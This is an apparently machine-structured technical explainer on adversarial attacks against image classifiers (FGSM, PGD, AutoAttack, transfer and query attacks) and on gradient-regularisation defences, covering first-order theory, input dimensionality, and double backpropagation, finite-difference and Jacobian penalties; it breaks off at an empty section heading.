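# Gradient regularisation as a defence for image classifiers: why it stops some attacks and not others

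## What are PGD attacks, transfer attacks and gradient regularisation?

Gradient regularisation trains a neural network so that its output changes little when its input changes slightly. Researchers have used it since the early 1990s to help networks cope with new data, and since about 2015 to defend image classifiers against adversarial examples. An adversarial example is an image that someone has deliberately changed slightly to make a classifier get it wrong. To a person it usually looks the same as the original. A network's loss measures how badly its prediction fits the correct label, and the input gradient is the derivative of that loss with respect to the pixels. The defence adds a term to the training objective that grows with the input gradient. Many attacks use the same gradient to work out which pixels to change.

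### Adversarial examples and the attacker's budget

A classifier computes a score for each class and assigns the image to the class with the highest score. For an image x correctly assigned to class c, *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) defines an adversarial example as an image z that the classifier assigns to a class other than c, that lies within a distance ε of x, and whose pixel values are all in the valid range from 0 to 1.

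The number ε is the perturbation budget, and its meaning depends on how the tester measures distance. Under the ℓ∞ norm, the distance between two images is the largest change to any single pixel value. Digital images often store each value in 8 bits, so with a budget of 8/255 the attacker can move every value up or down by up to eight of the 256 brightness levels. Under the ℓ2 norm, the distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so the attacker can make a few large changes or many small ones within the same budget.

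Budgets in different norms are not interchangeable. CIFAR-10, a standard test set of small colour photographs in ten classes, has images of 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 values per image. Shifting every value by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 distance of about 1.74, while Croce and Hein use an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 on the same images.

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a model still classifies correctly after a stated attack within a stated budget. It is an upper limit on the model's true robustness, because the attack may miss adversarial examples that a better attack could find.

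### From one gradient step to many

The simplest gradient attack is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced. It computes the input gradient once and moves every pixel value by the full budget in whichever direction raises the loss:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

Here y is the correct label, L is the loss and ∇ₓL is the input gradient. Each change is small, but an image can have thousands of values, and the effects add up. With ε = 0.25 on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, one of their networks misclassified 89.4% of the altered images.

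FGSM finds the most damaging perturbation in the ℓ∞ budget exactly for a linear classifier such as logistic regression, but only approximately for a deep network. A deep network's gradient changes as the image changes, so a direction that raises the loss at x may not keep raising it up to the edge of the budget. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) notes that FGSM was designed for speed, and describes a refinement by Kurakin and colleagues that takes several smaller steps and clips the result to the budget.

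Projected gradient descent, or PGD, is the standard form of that refinement. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write its update for ℓ∞ attacks as

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y)))

where α is the step size and Π is the projection back into the allowed region. A run goes as follows.

1. The attacker picks a random starting point within ε of the original image.
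2. At the current point, the attacker computes the input gradient afresh and moves each pixel value by α in the direction that raises the loss.
3. If a value has moved further than ε from its original, the projection sets it back to the limit. Clipping also keeps every value within the valid range for an image.
4. After a fixed number of steps the run ends. The attacker may then restart from a new random point, and the attack succeeds on that image if any of the runs does.

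For ℓ2 budgets, the attacker divides the gradient by its ℓ2 norm instead of taking signs, as in the one-step ℓ2 method that *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) describes. The projection then shrinks the whole perturbation if its ℓ2 norm exceeds the budget.

A network's accuracy under PGD depends on the attack's settings, such as the number of steps and restarts. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained a network against seven PGD steps of two brightness levels each, with a budget of eight levels. Seven such steps can cover 14 levels, so the attack can reach the edge of the budget and then change direction along it. The same trained network had 56.1% accuracy under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under 20 steps. On MNIST, a single network had 93.2% accuracy under 40 steps from one start and 89.3% under 100 steps with 20 restarts.

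Mądry and colleagues also ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of five images per dataset. Because the final losses clustered tightly, they conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would do much better than PGD. Croce and Hein later showed that standard PGD can be much weaker than other attacks, and traced many of its failures to its fixed step size and the loss function it usually uses.

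### What the attacker can see

FGSM and PGD, as described so far, are white-box attacks, meaning that the attacker uses the target model's own weights and gradients. Real attackers seldom have this access. The main reason to study white-box attacks is to test a system against the worst case, according to the taxonomy of attacks on machine learning by NIST (2025), the US standards institute. NIST's definition of white-box attacks also includes adaptive attacks, which an attacker designs with full knowledge of the defence.

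In a transfer attack, the attacker uses one model, the surrogate, to make adversarial examples, then applies them unchanged to another, the target. This often works because different networks trained for the same task tend to make related mistakes. The attacker needs no gradients from the target, but the surrogate must resemble it well enough, so the attack's success rate can vary a lot with the choice of surrogate.

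In a query attack, the attacker sends images to the target and uses only its outputs. NIST separates score-based attacks, in which the target returns its confidence in each class, from decision-based ones, in which it returns only the winning label. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) is score-based and works by random search. It first covers the image with one-pixel-wide vertical stripes, shifting the colours in each by plus or minus ε. Then it repeatedly picks a square at a random position, changes the perturbation inside it, and keeps the change only if it lowers the correct class's score relative to the highest-scoring other class. The squares shrink on a fixed schedule. Square Attack neither uses nor estimates gradients, so misleading gradients don't protect a model against it.

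Many papers call both transfer and query attacks "black-box". Mądry and colleagues, for instance, use the word for examples they transferred from other networks. A defence can perform quite differently against the two types because only a query attack can adjust to the target, which it does at every step.

### AutoAttack

Because each attack can fail for different reasons, Croce and Hein combined four of them into AutoAttack, a fixed test that needs no tuning for each new defence.

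- APGD on cross-entropy is a version of PGD that adds momentum, halves its own step size when progress stalls and maximises the loss most classifiers train on.
- Targeted APGD on the DLR loss (difference of logits ratio) pushes the image towards each of nine wrong classes in turn, with a loss that does not change if the model multiplies all its raw scores by a constant.
- FAB, from *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019), uses gradients to look for the smallest perturbation that changes the predicted class, instead of the largest loss within a budget.
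- Square Attack, with 5,000 queries per image, uses no gradients at all.

The DLR loss addresses a weakness of cross-entropy. When a model is almost certain of the right class, the gradient of the cross-entropy shrinks towards zero, and rounding can make it exactly zero, leaving PGD with no direction to follow. A designer can cause this by scaling up the model's raw scores, which doesn't make the model any more robust.

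AutoAttack counts a model as failing on an image if any of its four attacks succeeds. This helps when one attack works poorly against a particular defence, or when two attacks have similar success rates but succeed on different images. Croce and Hein ran it on 49 published models without random components. It gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper in all but one case, and the drop was more than ten percentage points for 13 models. The percentages below come from their CIFAR-10 tests at ℓ∞ budgets of about 8/255. They cover the network by Mądry and colleagues and three defences from 2020 by groups led by Pang, Chan and Xiao.

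| Model | No attack | APGD, cross-entropy | Targeted APGD, DLR | FAB | Square | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 87.14 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 |
| Pang | 93.52 | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 0.00 |
| Chan | 93.79 | 2.06 | 0.53 | 58.13 | 71.43 | 0.26 |
| Xiao | 79.28 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 |

A tester using only APGD on cross-entropy would have rated Pang's model far above the one by Mądry and colleagues, although Pang's has no robustness at this perturbation budget. Square Attack alone would have been just as misleading about Chan's model. On Xiao's model, FAB broke none of the correctly classified images, while Square Attack broke most of them.

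### Adversarial training

The network by Mądry and colleagues holds up because of adversarial training, the method against which researchers usually compare other defences. It treats training as a contest between an inner and an outer problem:

min over θ of the average of [ max over allowed δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner problem is to find the perturbation δ that increases the loss most, and the outer problem is to find the weights θ that keep the loss low under that perturbation. In practice, the training program runs PGD on each batch of images against the current weights, computes the ordinary loss on the altered images with their correct labels, and updates the weights to reduce that loss.

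In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues tried a form of adversarial training that needs less computation, using FGSM instead of PGD and mixing altered images with ordinary ones. Their network's error on FGSM examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. But a network can learn to resist a one-step attack while remaining vulnerable to others. Mądry and colleagues found that training on FGSM examples at large budgets gave no resistance to PGD.

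Training against PGD takes more computing time, since seven attack steps require seven extra gradient computations for every batch. It also lowers accuracy on ordinary images, from 95.2% to 87.3% for one CIFAR-10 network. In 2025 NIST still lists adversarial training as one of three kinds of defence that have proved resilient, along with formal verification and randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image. Gradient regularisation is not on that list, but part of its appeal is that it might give some of the same protection without running an attack during training.

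### The gradient penalty

In its most common form, gradient regularisation replaces the ordinary loss with

L(x, y) + λ · ‖∇ₓL(x, y)‖₂²

The second term, the gradient penalty, is the squared ℓ2 norm of the input gradient multiplied by a constant λ that the designer chooses. Setting λ = 0 gives ordinary training. As λ grows, the network fits the training labels somewhat less closely, but the loss becomes flatter around each training image.

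Gradient regularisation predates adversarial examples in deep networks by two decades. Drucker and Le Cun (1991), in *Improving generalization performance in character recognition*, added a term to the training objective so that small changes in the input would change the output less. Their aim was to improve accuracy on characters the network had not seen, rather than to resist attacks. They called the method double backpropagation because it uses backpropagation, the usual procedure for computing gradients in a network, twice. The first pass computes the input gradient, and the second computes how the weights affect that gradient. Drucker and Le Cun (1992), in *Improving generalization performance using double backpropagation*, reported significant gains across several architectures and test sets, and found that the method produced smaller weights.

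The second pass was an obstacle for a long time. *A Closer Look at Double Backpropagation* (Etmann, 2019) notes that Drucker and Le Cun worked out the formulas only for networks with one hidden layer. According to *Unifying Adversarial Training Algorithms with Flexible Deep Data Gradient Regularization* (2016), researchers first thought of penalising gradients as a defence around 2014, but had trouble computing the derivative of a gradient in deep networks. They used approximations instead, such as a separate penalty for each layer.

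Lyu, Huang and Liang (2015), in *A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples*, derived the penalty from a worst-case training problem like the one described above. They replaced the loss with a linear approximation around each image, which gives the inner problem an exact solution. The training objective then becomes the ordinary loss plus a multiple of the size of the input gradient, in a norm that depends on the attacker's budget. For an ℓ∞ budget, the worst perturbation under this approximation is the FGSM step. In their experiments, they trained on images perturbed along the gradient instead of computing the penalty itself.

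Their evidence for robustness was weak. They tested with random Gaussian noise rather than attacks. Under heavy noise, the error of a convolutional network on MNIST fell from 20.17% to 14.36%, but on CIFAR-10 at the same noise level it fell only from 16.88% to 16.80%. Random noise is also a poor substitute for an attack, because on average it has no component along the damaging direction. Goodfellow and colleagues had already trained a network on images with random noise of the same maximum size as an FGSM perturbation, and it still misclassified 86.2% of FGSM examples.

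In *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017) tested the penalty against attacks, using double backpropagation and the formula above. Their regularised networks resisted examples transferred from other models well but seemed vulnerable to white-box attacks.

An attacker who holds the weights can also run any transfer or query attack, so a white-box test done properly should give the lowest accuracy. It did for the CIFAR-10 network by Mądry and colleagues. Seven-step PGD on the network's own gradients left 50.0% accuracy, compared with 64.2% when the examples came from a separately trained copy and 86.0% when they came from a copy trained only on ordinary images. On Xiao's model, however, Square Attack, which does not use the model's weights, reduced accuracy more than any of the three gradient-based attacks. That is a symptom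 of gradient masking, in which a model's gradients do not lead to adversarial examples even though such examples exist. A defence can therefore look strong against transferred examples but be weak against white-box attacks. If its gradients are masked, it can also look strong against white-box attacks but be weak against an attacker who has never seen those gradients.

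## Why should a smaller input gradient make a classifier harder to fool?

The argument for penalising the input gradient relies on a linear approximation. If the loss near an image is close to a linear function of the pixel values, the gradient determines how much a small perturbation can increase the loss, so shrinking the gradient reduces that increase. The approximation is less accurate for networks whose gradient changes quickly as the pixel values change.

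### The largest increase in the loss

Write g for the input gradient ∇ₓL(x, y) at an image x, and δ for a perturbation. A first-order Taylor expansion replaces the loss near x with a linear function:

L(x + δ, y) ≈ L(x, y) + g · δ

The last term is a dot product, the sum of each pixel value's change multiplied by the gradient for that value. The attacker wants to make this sum as large as the budget allows.

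Under an ℓ∞ budget, the dot product is largest for the FGSM step, which moves every pixel value by ε in the direction that raises the loss. Each pixel value then adds ε times the absolute value of its gradient, so the total is ε‖g‖₁, where the ℓ1 norm ‖g‖₁ is the sum of those absolute values. Under an ℓ2 budget, the dot product is largest when δ points the same way as g, and it equals ε‖g‖₂.

Both results follow from one definition. For any norm that measures the perturbation, the dual norm ‖g‖* is the largest value of g · δ over all perturbations of size 1 or less. The largest first-order increase in the loss is therefore

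max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of g · δ = ε‖g‖*

For an ℓp budget, the dual norm is the ℓq norm with 1/p + 1/q = 1. The proof uses Hölder's inequality, a standard result about dot products, as in *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026).

Suppose an image has only three pixel values, the gradient is g = (0.6, −0.3, 0.1) and the budget is ε = 0.1.

| Budget | Best perturbation | Dual norm of g | Increase in the loss |
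|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, 0.1 | (0.1, −0.1, 0.1) | 0.6 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 1.0 | 0.1 |
| ℓ2, 0.1 | (0.088, −0.044, 0.015) | √0.46 ≈ 0.678 | about 0.068 |

The ℓ∞ attack causes the larger increase because it can move all three values by 0.1 at once, for a total ℓ2 length of 0.173. Halving every entry of g would halve both increases.

Random noise affects the loss far less than either attack. If each value moves up or down by ε at random, the typical change in the linearised loss is ε‖g‖₂. For a CIFAR-10 image whose 3,072 gradient entries all have the same size, the FGSM step raises the linearised loss by √3072, or about 55, times that amount.

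Turning the formula round gives an estimate of how far an image is from an error. Finlay, Calder and colleagues (2018), in *Lipschitz Regularized Deep Neural Networks Generalize and Are Adversarially Robust*, write it as

distance to error ≈ (L₀ − L(x, y)) / ‖g‖*

where L₀ is the loss at which the classifier starts to get the image wrong. For cross-entropy, L₀ is at most the logarithm of the number of classes, or about 2.30 for ten classes. It is at least log 2, or about 0.69, because a classifier that gives the correct class a probability above one half cannot prefer another. If the three-value image has a loss of 0.2 and errors start at 0.7, the estimated distance is 0.5 in the ℓ∞ norm and 0.74 in the ℓ2 norm. Halving the gradient would double both figures. But the first of them assumes that the gradient stays the same while every pixel value moves across half its range, which is a lot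 to ask of a neural network.

### Where the approximation is exact

The approximation is exact for a linear score. If a model's score is a weighted sum of the pixel values, with weights w, then perturbations of ℓ2 length up to ε can change the score by any amount from −ε‖w‖₂ to ε‖w‖₂. Sabelli (2026), in *Homogenization of ℓ2-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions*, uses this to replace the search over all perturbations with a search over a single number, however large ε is.

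However, the loss is usually a curved function of the score, so even a linear classifier's loss does not rise by exactly ε‖g‖*. For example, if a logistic regression classifier has a score of 2 in favour of the correct class and weights whose absolute values add up to 10, an attack with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1 can lower the score by 1. This raises the logistic loss from 0.127 to 0.313, an increase of 0.186, while ε‖g‖* at the original image is 0.119. The estimate is too low because the loss curves upwards, and the same happens for any loss that is convex in the input. *Revisiting Adversarial Risk* (2018) also shows that, for linear classifiers, the adversarial term in a training objective is at most ε times the dual norm of the weights, for any ε.

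For more general models the formula holds only as ε shrinks. Xie and Huo (2024), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Adversarial Training Estimator under ℓ∞-Perturbation*, prove that

average worst-case loss = average loss + ε · (average of ‖g‖*) + o(ε)

The term o(ε) is a remainder that becomes negligible compared with ε as ε approaches zero. The result does not give the size of that remainder at ε = 8/255. The proof also requires the loss to be differentiable, its gradient to be uniformly continuous and the average dual norm to be finite.

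Many image classifiers fail the continuity condition because they use ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged. The network's gradient can jump when a unit switches on or off. But unless an image sits exactly on one of these switching points, the network's raw scores are linear in some region around it, so the expansion works when ε is below some threshold that depends on the image.

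### Training on attacked images as a gradient penalty

Lyu and colleagues had used the first-order argument to turn worst-case training into a gradient penalty. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2019), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, did the same for Goodfellow and colleagues' mix of ordinary and attacked images, with equal weight on each. Let δ be the best first-order attack of size ε. By the expansion above, the loss on the attacked image is L(x, y) + ε‖g‖* plus a small remainder. Averaging it with the loss on the original image gives

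½ [L(x, y) + L(x + δ, y)] = L(x, y) + (ε/2) ‖g‖* + o(ε)

For small ε, training on an equal mix of clean and attacked images amounts to ordinary training with a penalty of weight ε/2 on the dual norm of the gradient. FGSM examples give an ℓ1 penalty, while ℓ2 attacks give an ℓ2 penalty, which Simon-Gabriel and colleagues identify with Drucker and Le Cun's double backpropagation. If the designer trains only on attacked images, as Mądry and colleagues did, the weight is ε instead of ε/2.

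This penalty uses the norm itself, whereas the common formula squares it. Finlay and Oberman (2019), in *Scaleable Input Gradient Regularization for Adversarial Robustness*, derive the square by replacing the fixed limit on perturbation size with a term that grows with the perturbation. The attacker can choose a perturbation δ of any size, but ‖δ‖²/(2c) is subtracted from the gain, where c is a constant. If the loss is linear, the attacker does best by moving a distance of c‖g‖*, for a net gain of (c/2)‖g‖*². The squared penalty thus corresponds to an attacker who moves further on images with larger gradients.

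Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested the equivalence on CIFAR-10. They trained many copies of one convolutional network, some with ℓ1 or ℓ2 gradient penalties, some on clean images mixed with one-step ℓ∞ or ℓ2 adversarial examples, and some against seven-step PGD. They varied the strength of each method and measured average gradient size, accuracy and vulnerability to PGD. The curves for each penalty and its matching one-step attack nearly coincided. All the methods, including training against PGD, gave about the same trade-off between accuracy and vulnerability.

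That is good evidence that first-order effects dominate for small perturbations. The experiment limited perturbations to 0.5% of the pixel range, or about 1.3/255, so it does not show whether first-order effects still dominate at the usual limit of 8/255, which is about six times larger.

The choice of norm made little difference either. In principle, the ℓ1 norm of a CIFAR-10 gradient can be anywhere from 1 to 55 times its ℓ2 norm, depending on how evenly the gradient spreads over the pixels. But in these networks the two norms were almost proportional, so a penalty on one also reduced the other.

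Training can control gradients only on the training images. As training went on, gradients in these networks shrank on those images but grew on test images, where robustness matters. The gap between the two was larger for larger images.

### Why larger images make the problem worse

A designer might hope that a network would have small gradients without any penalty. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues give a reason to expect the opposite, starting from a single neuron connected to all d pixel values. Designers usually set the starting weights at random with a variance of 1/d, so that the neuron's output has about the same size whatever the number of inputs. Each weight is then about 1/√d in size. An ℓ∞ attack makes all d contributions add up, so it changes the output by about

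ε · d · (1/√d) = ε√d

Goodfellow and colleagues predicted that the effect would grow in proportion to d, the number of input values, but they did not account for typical weights shrinking as d grows. With smaller weights, the predicted effect grows in proportion to √d. Going from 32 × 32 to 224 × 224 colour images therefore multiplies d by 49 and the predicted effect by 7.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues then extend the result to deep ReLU networks. The gradient of a class score with respect to one pixel value is a sum over all the paths from that pixel to the output. A path contributes the product of its weights if every unit along it is active, and nothing otherwise. Under the standard initialisation, each weight has a variance of 2 divided by the number of inputs to its unit, and about half the units are active. The factors of 2 and ½ cancel, and the number of paths cancels all the remaining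 factors except 1/d, where d is the number of pixel values in the image. The expected squared gradient per pixel value is therefore 1/d, whatever the depth or width of the network.

The ℓ1 norm of the gradient therefore grows as √d, while the ℓ2 norm does not depend on d. Robustness to ℓ2 attacks still falls as d grows if the typical change allowed per pixel stays the same, because the perturbation's ℓ2 norm then also grows as √d.

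This statement concerns orders of magnitude in an untrained network. It assumes that weights in different layers are independent, that weights into the same unit are uncorrelated, and that whether a unit is active does not depend on the weights. It covers fully connected and convolutional networks but not residual networks, which have connections that skip layers. Starting with smaller weights would not avoid the problem, because the signal in a deep network would fade before it reached the output.

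Other proofs reach a similar conclusion for random networks by looking at the distance to an error. *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ2 Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) covers networks in which each layer is much narrower than the one before. For most of them, following the gradient for an ℓ2 distance of roughly ‖x‖₂/√d flips the sign of the output. *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (2021) shows that one step of about that size is enough in two-layer networks. Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, extend this to networks with any fixed number of layers and a wide range of layer widths. They show that the gradient hardly changes within a fairly large region around the image, so the network is almost linear there. But if the number of layers grows fast enough with the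 input dimension, a random network has a nearly constant output and no adversarial examples.

Training changes the weights, so experiments are needed to find out whether this still holds for trained networks. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 to 64, 128 and 256 pixels per side by copying neighbouring pixels, which adds no information, and trained similar networks at each size. After training, the average ℓ1 norm of the gradient still grew in proportion to √d, and vulnerability grew with it. Accuracy on ordinary images did not depend on the size. Training against PGD weakened the growth, and stronger PGD training removed it at about the point where accuracy on ordinary images began to fall.

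More recently, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, trained 192 networks on three datasets of high-resolution photographs and AI-generated pictures, scaled down to between 64 and 400 pixels per side. They measured the mean squared change per pixel value that an attacker needed to fool a network on 90% of the images it had classified correctly. For the most robust network at each size, the required change fell by a factor of about 6 to over 20 from the smallest images to the largest.

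If the ℓ2 distance to an error stayed constant, as the first-order argument suggests, the required change would fall in proportion to the number of pixels, by a factor of 39. The factors for undefended networks varied more widely, from about 6.5 to about 130 on two of the datasets, depending on the architecture. The direction agrees with the theory, but √d is at best a rough guide to the rate in trained networks. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the cause lies in the networks, as Simon-Gabriel and colleagues argue, or in how images are distributed in high-dimensional space.

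### What a small gradient leaves open

The first-order argument only estimates the damage an attack can do, and the actual damage could be greater. Finlay and Oberman add a term for the error of the linear approximation to get a guarantee at a finite budget. They measure robustness with a margin loss M(x), the highest output for any wrong class minus the output for the correct class. This loss is negative while the classifier is right, and errors begin when it reaches zero.

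Their first bound uses only the largest gradient of the loss M at any input, measured in the dual norm. If its size is K, M cannot rise faster than K per unit of distance, so every adversarial example lies at least −M(x)/K from x. This bound holds without approximation at any distance, but it is usually too weak to be useful because one steep region sets K for every image. Finlay and Oberman measured an average ℓ2 gradient norm of 3.05 and a maximum of 122 in an undefended CIFAR-10 network.

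Their second bound uses the gradient at the image itself. Define ω(ε) as the largest amount, over all images and all perturbations within the budget, by which the true loss exceeds its linear approximation:

ω(ε) = max over x and ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of [M(x + δ) − M(x) − g · δ]

Here g is the gradient of M. Since g · δ is at most ε‖g‖*, no perturbation within the budget can raise the loss above M(x) + ε‖g‖* + ω(ε). The image therefore has no adversarial example closer than ε if

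−M(x) ≥ ε‖g‖* + ω(ε)

This too is exact at any ε, if the value of ω(ε) is correct. It holds for networks with ReLU units as well as smooth ones. Finlay and Oberman derive three conditions from it, which together are sufficient for robustness.

- There is a large gap between the current loss and the loss at which errors begin. Ordinary training works towards this by fitting the labels.
- The input gradient is small.
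- The linear approximation has a small error, ω(ε).

A gradient penalty acts directly only on the gradient term. Suppose the three-value image has outputs of 0.7 for the correct class and 0.2 for the runner-up, so the gap is 0.5. Suppose also that g = (0.6, −0.3, 0.1) is now the gradient of M. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1, the gradient term is 0.1, and the guarantee holds if ω(0.1) is at most 0.4. Halving the gradient raises that limit only to 0.45, and removing the gradient altogether raises it to 0.5. If ω(0.1) is 0.6, no reduction in the gradient is enough for the guarantee to hold.

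The penalty controls the slope of the loss at the training image, but not necessarily a short distance away. If the curvature (the rate at which the gradient changes) is 100, a loss that is flat at the image can still rise by 0.5 over a distance of 0.1.

Some ways of shrinking the gradient also shrink the gap. Dividing all of a network's raw scores by ten divides both their gradients and the correct class's lead by ten, so the same adversarial examples still fool the network. Finlay and Oberman use this to explain why one form of defensive distillation fails. That method uses a high "temperature" setting in the network's last layer, which makes the class probabilities more equal. This shrinks the gradients, but it also shrinks the difference in loss between a right answer and a wrong one.

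In Finlay and Oberman's CIFAR-10 networks, a squared ℓ2 penalty on the gradient reduced both the gradient and the approximation error. With λ = 0.1, the average gradient norm fell from 3.05 to 0.58, and their estimate of ω at an ℓ2 distance of 0.5 fell from 1.80 to 0.08. With λ = 1, the two values fell to 0.35 and 0.02. They computed the penalty with finite differences, comparing the loss at two nearby points, and they argue that this also discourages curvature. They did not report ω for a network trained with the exact penalty, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from smaller gradients alone.

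The bound is also not a guarantee when testers have to estimate ω(ε), as they must for all but the simplest networks. Finlay and Oberman estimated it by sampling batches of images and extrapolating to the largest value they would expect. For one network with a squared ℓ1 penalty, the resulting bound allowed an error rate of at most 19.4% at an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255, but their attacks produced an error rate of 24.9%.

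## Which gradient penalties are used, and how are they computed?

Some gradient penalties shrink the input gradient at each training image, while others shrink the change in the gradient around the image, which determines how inaccurate the linear approximation can be. Every penalty also adds computation to each weight update, and one that takes as much computation as PGD training is much less attractive.

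### The norm of the loss gradient

Ross and Doshi-Velez penalised the squared ℓ2 norm of the input gradient. For ℓ∞ attacks the dual norm is the ℓ1 norm, and Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, trained networks with

0.8 · L(x, y) + 1.2 · (ε/σ) · ‖∇ₓL(x, y)‖₁

on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Here ε is 4/255, and σ = 0.225 is the number by which they divide pixel values before the network receives them, so ε/σ is the budget in the network's own units. Relative to the ordinary loss, the gradient has a weight of 1.5 times the budget. The first-order argument gives a weight of exactly one budget for a network that trains only on attacked images, so this penalty is half as strong again.

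Training with either norm requires computing how each weight affects the input gradient. One step of double backpropagation on a batch of images goes as follows.

1. A forward pass computes the loss L(x, y) for each image.
2. A first backward pass computes the input gradient g. The software keeps a record of every operation in this pass, as it does for the forward pass.
3. The software computes the norm of g, multiplies it by λ and adds it to the loss.
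4. A second backward pass computes the derivative of this total with respect to the weights. Because g depends on the weights too, this pass runs back through the record of the first backward pass as well as that of the forward pass.
5. The optimiser changes the weights to reduce the total.

In a ReLU network, step 4 misses the jumps in the input gradient that occur when a weight change switches a unit on or off.

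In 2019, Finlay and Oberman considered double backpropagation too slow for large networks and replaced the gradient norm with a finite difference, so their training step needs no second derivatives.

1. A forward and a backward pass compute g, as before.
2. The software divides g by its own length to get a direction d of length 1. It then detaches d, meaning that it treats d as a fixed list of numbers from here on and forgets how d depended on the weights.
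3. A second forward pass computes the loss at x + hd, a distance h from the image. Finlay and Oberman set h to 0.01.
4. The penalty is λ times the square of the slope between the two points:

   [(L(x + hd, y) − L(x, y)) / h]²

5. An ordinary backward pass computes the derivative of the loss plus the penalty with respect to the weights, and the optimiser updates them.

Detaching d introduces no error when h is very small. The derivative of ‖g‖₂ with respect to a weight is the dot product of d with the derivative of g, which is also the result when d is held fixed.

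For ℓ∞ attacks, Finlay and Oberman use sign(g)/√N as the direction, where N is the number of pixel values. The penalty then approximates ‖g‖₁²/N. Their formula halves λ, but their published algorithm does not. The value of λ is therefore a poor guide to the strength of a penalty unless the reader knows exactly which version was used.

### Why the finite difference also discourages curvature

Suppose the loss along d starts with slope ‖g‖₂ and has a constant curvature κ. Then

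(L(x + hd, y) − L(x, y)) / h = ‖g‖₂ + κh/2

and the penalty is the square of the whole right-hand side. With a gradient norm of 1, a curvature of 100 and h = 0.01, the slope between the two points is 1.5 and its square is 2.25. The exact penalty would be 1 whatever the curvature. Training can therefore reduce the finite-difference penalty by flattening the loss at the image or by straightening it. In a ReLU network, the second evaluation can also pick up a change of slope if a unit switches between x and x + hd.

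Finlay and Oberman make the argument using ω, their measure of the linear approximation's error. The slope between the two points exceeds the true gradient norm by at most ω(h)/h, so they expect training to reduce ω(h) along with the gradient.

This controls curvature weakly, though. It acts only along d, and a loss that bends downwards along d lowers the penalty instead of raising it. The step is also short. An FGSM perturbation of 8/255 on a CIFAR-10 image is 174 times as long in the ℓ2 norm, so any straightening of the loss beyond the step is a side effect.

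### The Jacobian of the outputs

The loss gradient depends on how quickly the network's raw scores change and also on how confident the network is. The Jacobian J separates the two. It is a matrix with one row per class, and each row is the gradient of that class's raw score with respect to the pixel values. For cross-entropy,

∇ₓL = Jᵀ(p − y)

where p lists the predicted probabilities and y is 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere. A confident, correct network has p − y close to zero, so its loss gradient is small even if the scores change steeply.

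A classifier with one pixel value shows that a penalty on the loss gradient or the Jacobian can fall without the decision boundary moving. Let the score for the correct class be wx, let the image be x = 1, and let the loss be logistic. The decision changes at x = 0 for any positive w, so an attacker has to move x by the same distance whatever the value of w. Raising w from 2 to 3 cuts the squared loss gradient from 0.057 to 0.020, but it raises the squared Jacobian, w², from 4 to 9. Lowering w from 2 to 1 cuts the squared Jacobian from 4 to 1, although it increases the ordinary loss.

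Jakubovitz and Giryes (2018), in *Improving DNN Robustness to Adversarial Attacks using Jacobian Regularization*, penalise the Frobenius norm of J, the square root of the sum of its squared entries:

loss + λ · √(Σᵢ ‖J(xᵢ)‖²), with the sum over the training images xᵢ

They justify the penalty with a first-order estimate of the ℓ2 distance to the nearest misclassified input. By this estimate, the distance is at least the smallest gap between the correct class's score and another class's score, divided by √2 ‖J‖. They add the penalty in a second phase, after ordinary training, so a designer can apply it to an existing network.

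Calculating J exactly takes a lot of compute because J contains a separate gradient for each class, and a backward pass normally yields only one. Ten classes need ten passes and ImageNet needs 1,000, although Jakubovitz and Giryes count one extra backpropagation step per update. Their penalty still takes less compute than an earlier one by Hein and Andriushchenko, which penalises the differences between every pair of rows and so has 45 terms for ten classes and 499,500 for 1,000.

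Random projection removes the dependence on the number of classes. Hoffman, Roberts and Yaida (2019), in *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization*, draw a random vector v of length 1 with one entry per class, and use the identity

‖J‖² = C · average over v of ‖vJ‖²

where C is the number of classes. The product vJ is the gradient of a single number, the weighted sum of the scores with weights v, so one backward pass computes it. The factor C is there because each entry of v has an average square of 1/C. One random vector gives a noisy estimate for one image, but the noise partly cancels across a batch. With batches of 100 MNIST images and one vector per image, Hoffman and colleagues got nearly the same accuracy and Jacobian norm as with the exact calculation. The penalty cut the average norm on test images from 32.9 to 1.1 without reducing ordinary accuracy.

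*Gradient Regularization Improves Accuracy of Discriminative Models* (2017) had already used a random projection and found no loss of accuracy compared with the full norm. It also found that penalising the Jacobian of the raw scores worked somewhat better than penalising that of the probabilities.

### Weighting directions by the attacks

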